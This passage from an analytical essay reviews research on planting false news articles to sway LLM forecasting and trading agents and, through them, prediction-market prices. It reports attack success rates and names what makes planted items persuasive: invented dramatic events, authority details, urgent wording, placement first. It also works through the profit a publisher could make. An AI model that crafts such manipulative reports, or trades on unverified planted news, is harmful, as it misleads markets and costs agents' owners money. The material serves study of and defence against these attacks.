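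Models also follow the articles they read because doing so usually leads to correct answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model trained for forecasting. It answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the retrieved articles mentioned the right answer, but only 26% to 33% when they didn't. When the researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model adopted the article's claim and openly cited it in 81% of cases. In another 15%, it mentioned the article but didn't adopt the claim. A model skeptical enough to reject most of these articles might also lose much of the accuracy it gains from good sources.

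The models' written reasoning also relied on the false articles. Zhang and Stadie had another language model read the explanations behind the attacked stock forecasts. Among the forecasts from a single search, 95% relied on the false event and only 6% expressed any doubt that it was real, even though the instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable and told the model to weigh it critically. For individual agents in the AIA Forecaster, the figures were 77% and 4%.

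The AIA Forecaster's supervisor raised the issue in its reasoning more often, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single wire report or did not appear in other coverage. This rarely changed the result, because its confidence was high enough to override the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast toward the false article.

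A model's written reasoning doesn't always show everything that influenced its forecast. Sarfati and colleagues also removed genuine articles one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 23% of those cases the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Zhang and Stadie's figure of 95% is therefore good evidence that the models openly relied on the false event, but the event may also have influenced the other 5% of forecasts.

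Models can even fail to act on errors they could detect without outside information. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed the narrow-margin claim by itself, they caught the error at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, however, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about three quarters as much as valid ones did.

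Telling the models to check the numbers made them rely less on valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley see this as general skepticism that doesn't separate good evidence from bad, though Claude Opus 4.5 was more selective. On a scale where 1 means that the model fully adopts the source's figure, the instruction lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. Such an instruction may help when an article contains a mistake that a careful reader could find, but the false article about the plant could be written without one.

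### Two false reports that disagree

An attacker who wants to stop an agent from trading, rather than push it in one direction, might publish conflicting reports, since a forecaster that reads both should become less sure. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by adding a second false article that supported the opposite direction from the first.

Adding a second false article that contradicted the first did not make the models more cautious. With no false articles, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 30% with one false article and 31% with two opposing ones. The second article did weaken the attacker's control over direction, reducing the share of forecasts on the first article's side from 86% to 44%. But the typical forecast was nearly twice as large as it was with no false articles. The conflict appeared in the written reasoning in 83% of cases, yet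 none of the 614 explanations contained a hedge about the direction.

In a question about Texas Instruments, the forecast changed direction with the order of the false reports. Without any false reports, the model forecast a five-day gain of 0.6%. The researchers added two, one of a large supply contract with Apple and one of a federal antitrust suit. The model forecast a gain of 4.0% when the contract was listed first and a loss of 6.5% when the lawsuit was. The order of the articles carries no information about the company, so the two forecasts can't both be reasonable. Across all the questions, the content of the articles mattered more than their order, but listing an article first still raised the share of forecasts in the direction it supported by about nine percentage points.

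The experiment is weaker evidence about the models' confidence than it first appears, because each model had to give the expected return as a single number, with no range. The Texas Instruments reports also didn't strictly contradict each other, since a company can win a contract and face a lawsuit in the same week. A model can therefore make a large forecast while being very uncertain. The models' explanations contained no hedging, which is better evidence that they weren't being cautious.

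The AIA Forecaster did slightly better because its agents took different sides and their forecasts partly canceled out. Even so, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on with both articles present, compared with 76% when there were none. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in advice on subjects such as health and finance. The smaller models tested often flagged conflicts between documents, but those that did gave no safer recommendations. The paper's automated scoring agreed poorly with human judges, so the pattern is more reliable than the numbers.

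### How much a careful reader should believe

A reversal isn't always a mistake, even though the article was false. The model had no information showing that it was false, and a forecaster that ignored all unconfirmed news would lose most of the value of news. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that deferring completely to a source and disregarding it completely can both be worse than something in between. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, so it shows how far the forecast should move.

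Suppose 1,000 contracts like the one on the plant all trade at 30 cents, and the price is right on average. The regulator approves 300 plants and does not approve the other 700. Before 10% of the approvals, someone leaks the decision and a trade site reports it, which produces 30 articles. In 1% of the other cases, a reporter publishes the same story by honest mistake, which adds 7 more. Of these 37 articles, 30 are followed by an approval, so a reader who sees one should forecast an 81% chance of approval.

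Now suppose manipulators also plant the article in some share of all cases, whatever the regulator will do, and that no case has more than one article. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the right answer changes.

| Share of cases with a planted article | Articles before an approval | Articles with no approval | Correct forecast after reading one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 7 | 81% |
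| 2% | 36 | 21 | 63% |
| 10% | 60 | 77 | 44% |

The odds of approval after reading the article equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the article is to appear if approval is coming than if it isn't. The ratio is 10 with no manipulators, 4 when they target 2% of cases and about 1.8 when they target 10%. A forecast that starts at 30% rises above 50% only if the ratio exceeds 2.3. With the other numbers unchanged, that requires manipulators to target fewer than about 6% of cases.

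An agent that moved from 30% to 63% after reading the false article would have reasoned correctly if planted articles were rare. An agent that moved from 30% to 95% would have overreacted, because that move requires a likelihood ratio of about 44, more than the article deserves even if no one manipulated the news. These experiments count both as reversals, so a high reversal rate shows that the models are vulnerable but doesn't prove that they reason badly.

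A fairer test is whether a model's response changes with the things that should change the ratio, and the models do badly on it. An unknown site should persuade less than a newspaper with a good record, because a larger share of the site's surprising stories will be false. Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles as coming from major wire services, obscure sites or the outlets most common in their archive, and the average forecast moved by 21.2 to 21.5 points under each label. Their program condensed the articles into bullet points before forecasting, which may have removed some of the labels.

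Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested the same ability without that step. They asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named news site had given a different one, and asked again. Across 132 sites, a site's reliability barely affected how much the models changed their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much effect, though that was also small. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5, were better at moving toward claims that were closer to the truth, but no better at judging sources.

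Models also give hearsay almost the same weight as fact. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) described everyday scenes to recent models and added one piece of information, either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". Evidence for a statement raised the probability GPT-6.1 Sol gave it by 26 points when presented as fact and by 23 as hearsay. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 25 and 24. The models discounted hearsay more when it counted against a statement. Jhang had no correct answers to compare these changes with, but a remark from an unnamed person should usually count for noticeably less than an established fact.

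The clearest violation of Bayes' rule comes from much smaller models. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave them multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. In one test, the researchers told the models that the suggestion came from a predictor with 25% accuracy, no better than guessing among four options. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the suggestion should have no effect. Both models in this test still moved substantially toward it, even when the stated accuracy was zero. These models have only about 2 billion parameters, so stronger ones may not make this mistake.

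Several articles from one author can also move a forecast further than they should. One of Lu and Zhang's questions asked whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. Planting five false articles raised the forecast from 15% to 95%, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 108. Five reports with a ratio of just over 2.5 each would justify that increase if they were independent, meaning that none derived from another or from a common origin. But a single attacker had produced all five, so together they deserved little more weight than one.

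A reader who can't confirm an event can still notice when nobody else reports it. Suppose other outlets confirm four out of five genuine leaks about the plant within a day, but repeat only one in ten false reports. If manipulators target 2% of cases and a day passes with no other coverage, the correct forecast falls from 63% to about 38%. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor sometimes mentioned this kind of evidence but rarely acted on it.

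Making the agent apply Bayes' rule explicitly doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. When the researchers instead had a language model estimate the likelihoods and combined them using Bayes' rule, the forecasts were less accurate. The result depends on the accuracy of those estimates. For the plant article, they depend on how often such reports are fabricated, which none of these experiments measured.

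## How false reports change an agent's orders

An agent that reads the false article about the plant may raise its forecast and still place no order. Suppose the contract trades at 30 cents, and the agent gives one third of the weight to its own forecast and two thirds to the market price, trading only when the blend differs from the price by at least 10 cents. If the article raises the agent's forecast from 30% to 59%, the blend comes to just under 40% and the agent does nothing. At 61%, the blend passes 40%, and the Kelly criterion calls for spending about 15% of the agent's capital. A limit of 5% per contract would cut that order by two thirds, and an agent that already held the maximum would buy nothing.

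Reversal rates are therefore a poor guide to an agent's orders. They count forecasts that cross 50%, but a trader compares the forecast with the price. A rise from 30% to 49% is not a reversal, yet an agent that trusted its forecast would have a strong reason to buy at 30 cents.

False news can also lead an agent to place orders it would not otherwise have placed. Zhang and Stadie treated a single-stock forecast as worth trading on if it predicted a move of at least 0.5 percentage points over one day or 1.5 over five. One false article cut the share of forecasts below these thresholds by more than half.

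### What changed the decision

Wang and Saxena measured orders directly, in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their agent follows price trends, and most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini. They recorded the agent's decision based on a day's ordinary news, then added a short planted item and ran the agent again. They put the item directly into the text the model read, so the agent was exposed to it every time. The attack success rate is the share of decisions that differed from the original, so it measures only the effect of an item that the agent has already read.

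Chance explains almost none of the changes, because when the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times with nothing added, the agent never changed its action or the number of shares. But they did not add neutral items for comparison. Neutral articles changed many of the forecasts in Lu and Zhang's experiment, so extra text alone may explain some of the changes here too.

False information had an average success rate of 61.7%, but the rate varied widely by type of claim. Invented events, such as the arrest of a chief executive, changed 79% of decisions. Fake technical indicators changed 65%, claims of agreement among several sources changed 62%, selective evidence 53%, and vague talk about the market's mood 51%. Two of the invented events changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. The ten runs on each stock were nearly identical, so Wang and Saxena treat this result as 15 observations,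 which are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

They also tested 22 items that imitated specific types of market news. False regulatory and legal news changed 67% of decisions on average, ranging from 87% for a rumor about export controls to 29% for a report of an SEC investigation. Vague stories about a stock's momentum or decline changed 26% of decisions.

These items usually pushed the agent in the intended direction. Of the 543 decisions that changed, 474 matched that direction exactly. In another 60, bad news made an agent hold instead of buying as planned, which also helps someone who wants the price to fall. Only nine went the opposite way. Moving a price requires this control over direction, because random errors by many agents would largely cancel out.

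The choice of stock mattered more than the kind of claim. Average success ranged from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon. This was partly because the agent's original plans differed between stocks. False information changed 68% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent had planned to hold and 48% on the five it had planned to buy.

The difference between the two groups is largest for fake indicators, which succeeded 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold and 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that fake indicators cannot overturn a purchase that the real ones already support. A simpler explanation is that the example they print is favorable to the stock, and good news gives an agent no reason to cancel a purchase. An attack that encourages what the agent already planned counts as a failure, even if the agent treated the fake indicators as real.

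The same problem affects the comparison between good and bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and one of weak earnings only 22%, but most of the agents owned no shares to sell. In a separate test, the success rate was 58% when the agent owned nothing and zero when it held the stock. The agent holding the stock had been about to sell anyway, so the zero doesn't indicate skepticism either.

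### Cautious settings and other news

Wang and Saxena's agent has three settings for how readily it trades. The aggressive setting requires it to take a position whenever the price trend is clear, while the cautious one lets it trade only when confidence is high. On five stocks, the average success rate was 70% with the aggressive setting, 55% with the middle one and 28% with the cautious one.

The 28% is an average of two very different results. With the cautious setting, false news changed no decisions on Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, where the agent had planned to hold, but it changed 70% of them on Amazon and Tesla, where the agent had planned to buy. On Tesla, the aggressive setting changed fewer decisions, 50%, probably because an agent that buys only when it is confident needs little bad news to call off a purchase. A cautious setting can therefore stop an attacker from creating trades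 without stopping one who wants to prevent them. The person who placed the article about the plant needs agents to buy, so cautious agents with no plans to trade would be difficult targets. But this evidence comes from only five stocks, with three runs for each combination of item and stock.

The agent mostly ignored false reports about companies other than the one it was trading. These reports changed only 7% of its decisions, nearly all involving related businesses. For example, false news about other technology companies sometimes affected trades in Nvidia, and false news about Amazon sometimes affected trades in Google. The agent checked which company a report was about, but this did not establish whether the report was true.

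Adding more news to the feed offered no protection. Wang and Saxena surrounded one false item with 12 to 240 other headlines, and it still changed every decision on the three stocks they tried. But the extra headlines were general market commentary, repeated from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the false claim. They leave for future work a more realistic test, in which genuine reports about the same company contradict the false one. That test matters most for large companies, which reporters cover all day. A small industrial plant might have no coverage that could contradict the false report.

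### Other models

The main experiment placed the planted item at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial. Real false news carries no such label, so Wang and Saxena also placed items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labeled item but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items looked like normal news. The rates for ordinary headlines were 60% for GPT-4o-mini, 70% for GPT-4.1-mini and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look immune even if unlabeled attacks would change its decisions.

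These rates of 46% to 72% come from the 12 items that had worked best against GPT-4o-mini, on three stocks, so an average false report would probably work less often. But the items worked on all the other models too, even though none had been written for those models.

A larger model, GPT-4o, was better at detecting claims that conflicted with its own data. On five of the strongest items, it was never misled by fake indicators or by claims that several sources agreed. But invented events, such as an executive's arrest, changed 93% of its decisions, because the prices and indicators could not show whether the events had happened.

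GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed 45% of its decisions on the same five items, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 44%, but its weaknesses were different. Fake indicators changed 60% of its decisions and invented events changed 43%. The invented events changed nothing on the two stocks where it had planned no trade. That may be less because it disbelieved them than because an investor with no shares has nothing to sell. The researchers could not reduce the randomness in GPT-5's answers as they had for the other models, and they used the majority of three runs as its original decision. Some of the 45% may therefore be due to chance. Stronger models have come out since, and these results do not show how they would respond.

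Another limit is that the agent worked in a single call, so it could not search for confirmation. When Wang and Saxena tested teams of agents, the results depended heavily on how the team was organized. They also tested only stocks, and their agent chose an action directly from the news without stating a probability. An agent trading the plant contract would normally make a forecast and compare it with the price. That extra step could prevent an order or make it larger, so the success rates do not carry over directly to event contracts.

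### The conflict over signs of credibility

In Wang and Saxena's study, a false report that a chief executive had been arrested changed every decision. It changed none when the researchers removed either the details that lent it authority, such as a mention of investigators, or the wording that presented it as breaking news. Across the claims they edited, describing a claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, while length made little difference.

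Lu and Zhang's result seems to conflict with this, because their false articles moved forecasts by almost exactly the same amount whether the label named a major wire service or an obscure site. Wang and Saxena discuss the conflict and conclude that a trading agent weighs signs of credibility that a forecaster ignores. That may be true, but the two experiments differ in other ways that could also explain the conflicting results.

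Lu and Zhang varied the name of the outlet, while Wang and Saxena varied details inside the story. All of Lu and Zhang's articles were written like professional news reports, with quotations from named officials, so the text had the same signs of credibility whichever outlet was named. Some of Wang and Saxena's edits also removed real content, such as a halt in trading, which is itself important news about a stock.

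The outlet's name may also never have reached Lu and Zhang's forecasting model, which worked from summaries. Their published instructions have a place for the article's text but none for its publisher. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Stadie's instructions did show a source beside each passage, and articles from invented outlets still reversed most opposing forecasts. Zhang and Stadie did not test the same articles under well-known names, but Ashkinaze and colleagues named real news sites to their models and found that a site's reliability barely mattered.

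Alternatively, the edits may have weakened the agent's belief only slightly. In the plant example, an agent with a forecast of 61% places a large order and one with a forecast of 59% places none. If the original claim left Wang and Saxena's agent just above such a threshold, a small loss of credibility could take the success rate from 100% to zero. The same loss would barely change an average of probabilities, the measure Lu and Zhang used.

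The evidence for the collapse is also thin. Wang and Saxena tested each claim on a single stock, with five nearly identical runs per version. The fall to zero occurred with the arrest claim. Lu and Zhang used 500 questions. The collapse shows that a few words can decide whether an agent trades, but not that they usually do.

One experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would independently vary the outlet's name, the authorities mentioned and the urgency of the wording in several dozen false reports, making sure that all three reached the model. The same model would give a probability in some runs and place an order in others, at a range of market prices. If thresholds explain the conflict, the edits would shift probabilities slightly and change orders only when the forecast was close to the trading threshold. If details inside the story matter and the outlet's name does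 not, both probabilities and orders would respond only to the details. If Wang and Saxena are right, the edits would change orders at many different prices but leave the probabilities almost unchanged.

### False news that agents read but did not act on

Most of an agent's decisions can stay the same even when it reads a great deal of false news. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of writing false news for their Bitcoin agent, which chose each day whether to buy, sell or hold. Three were general methods adapted to financial news, and the fourth was their own system, AutoRedTrader.

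| Method | False share of the items retrieved | Decisions changed, out of 60 | Agent's final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false news | 0% | 0 | 23.5% |
| Fake-news writing | 73% | 9 | 39.9% |
| Prompts designed to bypass safeguards | 35% | 10 | 52.7% |
| Automated attack generator | 44% | 13 | 44.2% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 | 22.3% |

AutoRedTrader changed 16 decisions, a success rate of 26.67%. This was the highest of the four methods, but only three decisions more than the next best. Liu and colleagues do not report how many decisions would change if the agent ran twice on real news.

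AutoRedTrader's rate is less than half of Wang and Saxena's 61.7%, even though it learned from the agent's earlier responses, which an outside publisher could not normally see. This is probably partly because AutoRedTrader made small changes to genuine stories, such as altering a figure or a stated cause, while Wang and Saxena's most effective items were reports of invented, dramatic events. Zhang and Stadie found a similar gap in forecasts. A genuine article with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, while a wholly invented article reversed 74%.

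Liu and colleagues' agent could also use stored memories and past prices. When the researchers gave it a summary of recent price patterns and what had followed similar patterns before, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11. A price history may help an agent judge a story about Bitcoin's momentum, but it would be little help in checking whether a regulator had approved a plant.

### Gains and losses

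In three of the four Bitcoin campaigns, the deceived agent earned more than the agent that read only real news. Under AutoRedTrader, the return was 1.2 percentage points lower than with real news. Liu and colleagues cite this as supporting evidence of harm, but warn that returns are sensitive to individual trades. When AutoRedTrader did not tamper with the agent's instructions, the agent earned 39.4%, well above its return with only real news.

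Wang and Saxena found similarly mixed results. They simulated two months of trading in six stocks, starting with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false item made almost no difference to the final balance. When they repeated the false news throughout the period, favorable items left the agent an average of $1,309 better off than without them. Most of that came from a $4,904 gain on the chip maker Micron. Without Micron, the average gain was $590, and the agent lost $698 on Apple.

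Unfavorable news cost the agent an average of $309, with results ranging from a loss of $799 to a gain of $353. It kept the agent out of several stocks that later rose. Each favorable item led the agent to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, most of its $20,000 in buying power. The account's worst fall from a previous peak was an average of 7.9 percentage points deeper than without the false news. The owner was taking much more risk than the agent's strategy called for, even when the account made money.

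A bad decision can lose more money when the position is larger. In *TradeTrap*, Yan and colleagues gave fabricated stories to both of their stock-trading agents. The flexible agent kept 69% of its money invested on average and at one point had 77% of its portfolio in a single stock. The agent that followed a fixed sequence invested 27% on average and never put more than 19% in one stock. Its largest fall from a peak was 1.0%, compared with 4.9% for the flexible agent. Yan and colleagues attribute this stability to the agent's structure, not to any ability to resist misinformation. They measured portfolio performance, not the share of decisions that changed, so the smaller losses do not show that the fixed-sequence agent was harder to deceive.

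An agent's profits are a poor test of whether it has been deceived, because a false report can point in the right direction by luck. Zhang and Stadie compared stock forecasts made with and without false articles to what the market later did. The forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the articles and 52% with them, a difference well within chance. But when the article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The articles pointed the right way about half the time, so the gains and losses in accuracy canceled out. An owner who checked only the agent's overall record would have seen no sign that false articles were changing its forecasts.

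All of these simulations used historical prices, which did not respond to the false news or to the agents' orders. In a real market, other traders might act on the same report first. The deceived agent would then buy at a higher price and could lose money when the report was found to be false, so the simulated gains are probably too high.

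## How changed orders move a price and who gains

How much the deceived agents' orders raise the price of the plant contract depends on how much money the agents trade on the changed forecasts, how similarly they react, and how deep the market is, meaning how much money it takes to move the price.

Agents usually spend much less on a forecast than they own, because most of them stop buying as the price rises. The agent from the earlier example blends its forecast with the market price and trades only if the result is at least 10 cents from that price, so it buys only if its forecast is at least 30 points above the price. If the false article raises its forecast to 61%, it buys at 30 cents and stops at 31. It would need a forecast of 90% to keep buying up to 60 cents.

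Opposing orders cancel out, so the price moves further when more of the deceived agents' money is bet the same way. If they spend $3 betting on approval for every $1 they spend betting against it, the price moves about as far as if they had half the money and bet it all on approval. How consistently agents react depends partly on the type of claim. In Wang and Saxena's stock tests, changed decisions matched the intended direction 91% of the time for regulatory and legal news, but only 52% of the time for vague stories about a stock's momentum. An invented regulatory decision, like the one about the plant, should therefore push most agents the same way.

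### The profit on the plant contract

Depth is easiest to calculate with an automated market maker, which is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Some early prediction markets used a design by Robin Hanson called the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program counts the "yes" contracts (*y*) and "no" contracts (*n*) that traders hold, and calculates

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

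A trader pays the amount by which the trade raises *C*. The constant *b* sets the market's depth. The price of a "yes" contract is e^(*y*/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets, so raising that price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ costs

*b* × ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)).

Suppose *b* is 1,000. Before the false article appears, its publisher buys 228 contracts for 1,000 × ln(0.70/0.65) = $74, which raises the price from 30 to 35 cents. The deceived agents then spend 1,000 × ln(0.65/0.40) = $486 and push the price to 60 cents. The publisher sells the 228 contracts for $131, a gain of $57 before fees, and the sale lowers the price to 54 cents.

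The table repeats the calculation for a market 100 times deeper and for agents with less money.

| Depth (*b*) | Publisher pays | Agents spend | Price after agents buy | Publisher sells for | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $74 | $486 | 60 cents | $131 | $57 |
| 1,000 | $74 | $243 | 49 cents | $105 | $31 |
| 100,000 | $7,411 | $48,551 | 60 cents | $13,062 | $5,651 |
| 100,000 | $7,411 | $24,275 | 49 cents | $10,538 | $3,127 |
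| 100,000 | $7,411 | $486 | 35.3 cents | $7,480 | $69 |

Halving the agents' money cuts the gain by about 45% at either depth. The publisher can make a much larger profit in the deeper market, but only if the deceived agents bring tens of thousands of dollars. If they bring only the original $486, the publisher earns less than 1% on a stake of $7,411, and fees could easily turn that into a loss.

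If the agents still stop at 60 cents, even a larger first purchase can earn the publisher at most about $95 in the thin market, with *b* at 1,000, on a stake of $232. The publisher can also lose money. If a denial brings the price back to 30 cents before the publisher sells, the 228 contracts fetch only $63, a loss of $11.

### Who gets the agents' money

The agents buy 1,025 contracts at an average of 47 cents each. If the true chance of approval is still 30%, those contracts are worth $307 on average, so the agents lose $178 on average. The publisher takes $57 of this. The market maker can expect to keep the other $120 or so because it sold to the agents at inflated prices, so whoever trades against deceived agents can earn more than the person who deceived them.

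Polymarket and Kalshi run their main markets on order books rather than this kind of market maker. In an order book, traders post offers to buy or sell at prices they choose. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) dates Polymarket's order book to 2021. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that traders in an order book can change or cancel their offers when news arrives. If sellers of the plant contract believe the false article, they will withdraw their cheap offers, and spending $486 will move the price further than the formula predicts. If they doubt the article, they may offer more contracts, and the price will move less. The formula therefore indicates the scale of the profit but doesn't predict the profit on a particular exchange.

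### What it costs to move real prices

Many real markets are about as thin as the first example. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on this year's congressional races. In 69% of the Polymarket markets with open orders and less than $10,000 in bets, $100 would have moved the price by 5 cents or more. With *b* at 1,000, $100 would raise the plant contract from 30 to almost 37 cents, so 1,000 is a realistic value for a little-traded contract. The group estimated its figure from offers in the order book at the time, not from actual trades, so it leaves out any new offers other traders might have made in response.

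The best-known contracts are far deeper. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* examined Kalshi's order book for the contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Raising the last traded price from 30 to 33 cents would have taken a little more than $30,000, and according to the article, other traders would probably have quickly pushed it back down. In the formula, that cost corresponds to a *b* of about 685,000. Contracts on financial and economic events may be fairly thin. Risk.net's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* found patchy trading and high price impact in them.

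One trader's bet on the California governor's race moved a real price by much more than 5 cents. After San Jose mayor Matt Mahan entered the race, a Polymarket user spent more than $44,000 on contracts that paid if he won. His implied chance of winning rose as high as 96%, while polls put his support at about 4%. The price then fell as other traders bet against him. The *New York Post* and the *California Post* had already reported a surge of support, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai news site that drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The buyer's motive is unknown, and a sincere bet would have had the same effect.

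Prices are therefore easiest to move where there is least money to win. A publisher could repeat the scheme in many thin markets, and a hundred successes at $57 each would match the gain from one success in the deeper market. But each contract would need its own false article, because Wang and Saxena's agent mostly ignored reports about other companies. The stronger motive for moving the price of a single thin contract is probably a gain outside the market worth more than $57.

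### Headlines about the odds

News organizations now give prediction-market prices a large audience. CNN and CNBC have agreements to use Kalshi's prices in their coverage, and Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, has one with Polymarket. Michigan Public (2026) reported that announcers at this year's Golden Globes read out Polymarket odds before every commercial break. Some broadcast prices come from very small markets. Bangkokbiznews describes a CNN segment on the next Speaker of the House that cited a Kalshi market with $16,000 in total trading. In markets of about that size, a few hundred dollars could change the odds by 10 percentage points.

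When Mahan's price reached 13% in a $4 million Kalshi market, San José Spotlight reported it alongside polls that put him under 5%. But the odds were still the reason for the story, and they brought him some favorable attention.

Political parties saw the value of such attention long before these deals. Free Systems quotes an email that the local headquarters of Germany's Free Democratic Party sent to members before Berlin's 1999 election. A newspaper was publishing daily prices from a political betting market, and the party's price was 4.23%. The party explained that many citizens read the prices like poll results, and asked members to buy its contracts so that the price would rise in the final days. It wanted a higher published price, whether or not the contracts made a profit.

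Candidates also use favorable odds in their campaigns. Breen's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* reports that Eric Swalwell, then a congressman running for governor of California, told an audience he was on top of "every predictive market" and posted a chart of his Kalshi odds. There is no suggestion that he manipulated them. KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor’s Race?* reports that Kalshi blocked a major donor, Stephen Cloobeck, after he tried to bet about $1,000 on Swalwell, a close friend. An exchange can block a trader it recognizes, but not someone who only publishes a false article and lets other people's agents buy.

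A publisher who wants a headline also saves money by letting the agents do the buying. Raising the plant contract from 30 to 60 cents by trading would take $560 of the publisher's own money with *b* at 1,000, and about $383,000 in a market as deep as the one on Vance. If a false article deceives enough agents, their owners pay instead. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), co-founder David Szakonyi warns that deliberately moving election odds could amount to undeclared financial support for a campaign. If the money came from deceived agents, it would be even harder to trace to the campaign's supporters.

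Better odds probably win a candidate few votes. Free Systems reviews several experiments and finds small effects. In one, researchers told some voters in a rerun of a tied Massachusetts race that the first vote had come down to a single ballot, and turnout barely changed. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist who studies prediction markets, told Breen that the risk is greatest early in a primary, when several candidates are still competing to be the main choice of one group of voters. Mahan was in roughly that position when his price jumped.

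In 2024, a US appeals court also found too little concrete evidence to block Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. The CFTC had argued that the odds could affect fundraising, campaign morale and turnout. The court said that proof of campaigns urging supporters to buy contracts could change its analysis. The Berlin email is an example of such a campaign, though from another country and a much older market. But someone who believes a better price will help may try to manipulate it even if they are wrong about its effect on voters.

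### Decisions tied to a price

A false report may be worth more when somebody uses the price to make a decision. Suppose the plant's owner is negotiating a loan and the lender checks the prediction market. A rise from 30 to 60 cents could help the owner borrow millions of dollars. The owner could gain without holding any contracts, and the lender might never see the false article behind the price.

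In a market designed to guide decisions, a successful manipulator may lose nothing on the trades. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, one market predicts the share price after a dismissal. An ally of the executive could lower that prediction by publishing a false report and selling contracts. If the board then kept the executive, the exchange would refund all trades in that market, so neither the ally nor the deceived agents would lose money on them. Shareholders would lose money if the board had made the wrong choice.

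### One post and thousands of agents

Wang and Saxena argue that a single post could move many portfolios at once, because thousands of agents read the same feeds and follow nearly identical rules. But they tested one agent at a time, and the agent placed orders worth about $16,000 after each favorable false item. The same headlines worked on models from three companies, which is some evidence that different agents would react alike.

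Wang and Saxena infer the effect of many agents from these results. They multiply the $16,000 by the number of agents reading the post, so 1,000 agents would place $16 million in orders. They also estimate that someone who traded ahead of those orders could make roughly $10 per agent, or $10,000 in this example. They did not measure how many agents read any feed or how far the orders would move a price, and they leave open how many agents it would take to make the scheme worthwhile. They also assume that each agent's effect is separate, but note that the impact would grow faster than the number of agents if the orders arrived within seconds of each other.

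Real agents would probably differ from one another more than copies of one experimental agent do. In Zhang and Stadie's search tests, some designs rarely found a planted article and others nearly always did. Agents also run on different schedules, and some would have cautious settings or already hold as much of a contract as their limits allow. They would respond more alike to a dramatic report on a widely read feed than to an article on an obscure site.

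In a thin prediction market, ten deceived agents spending $50 each on the plant contract would supply the $486 needed to move its price from 35 to 60 cents. In a market as deep as the one on Vance, the same move would take about $333,000, or more than 6,600 such agents. If only one agent in five both found the article and bought, about 33,000 would have to be following the contract. Extra agents stop moving the price once it reaches the most that any of them will pay. Wang and Saxena's agent has no such ceiling, because it chooses a number of shares and buys at the market price. A crowd of stock-trading agents like this one could therefore push a price further than a crowd that compares each price with a forecast.

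### The search for a live case

None of the real price moves described so far, from Avon's shares to the Mahan contract, has been traced to content aimed at AI agents. The fake Los Angeles poll is the closest to such a case, but nobody has established whether any buyers were programs. The experiments by Wang and Saxena and by Zhang and Stadie could not have moved a live price, because neither team published its false reports where real traders would find them.

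Polymarket has investigated dozens of bets on the midterms for possible insider trading and manipulation and referred at least two of the investigations to the CFTC, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Polymarket's public records show which wallet bought a contract and when, but not whether a person or a program decided to buy, or what the buyer had read. Proof would require the agent's own logs, showing that it retrieved the false article, raised its forecast and then placed the order. The owner holds those logs and may have no reason to check them, especially if the trade made money.

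## Whether other traders correct the price

The publisher of the false article makes money only if nobody pushes the plant contract back down from 60 cents before the sale. Many economists expect other traders to push it down, because anyone who bets against a wrong price can profit. In their account, some traders know the price is wrong, have the money to act, and act before anyone relies on it, while the traders who caused the error lose money and have less to bet next time. If all of this is true, false news can cause only brief errors.

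### Evidence that manipulation fails

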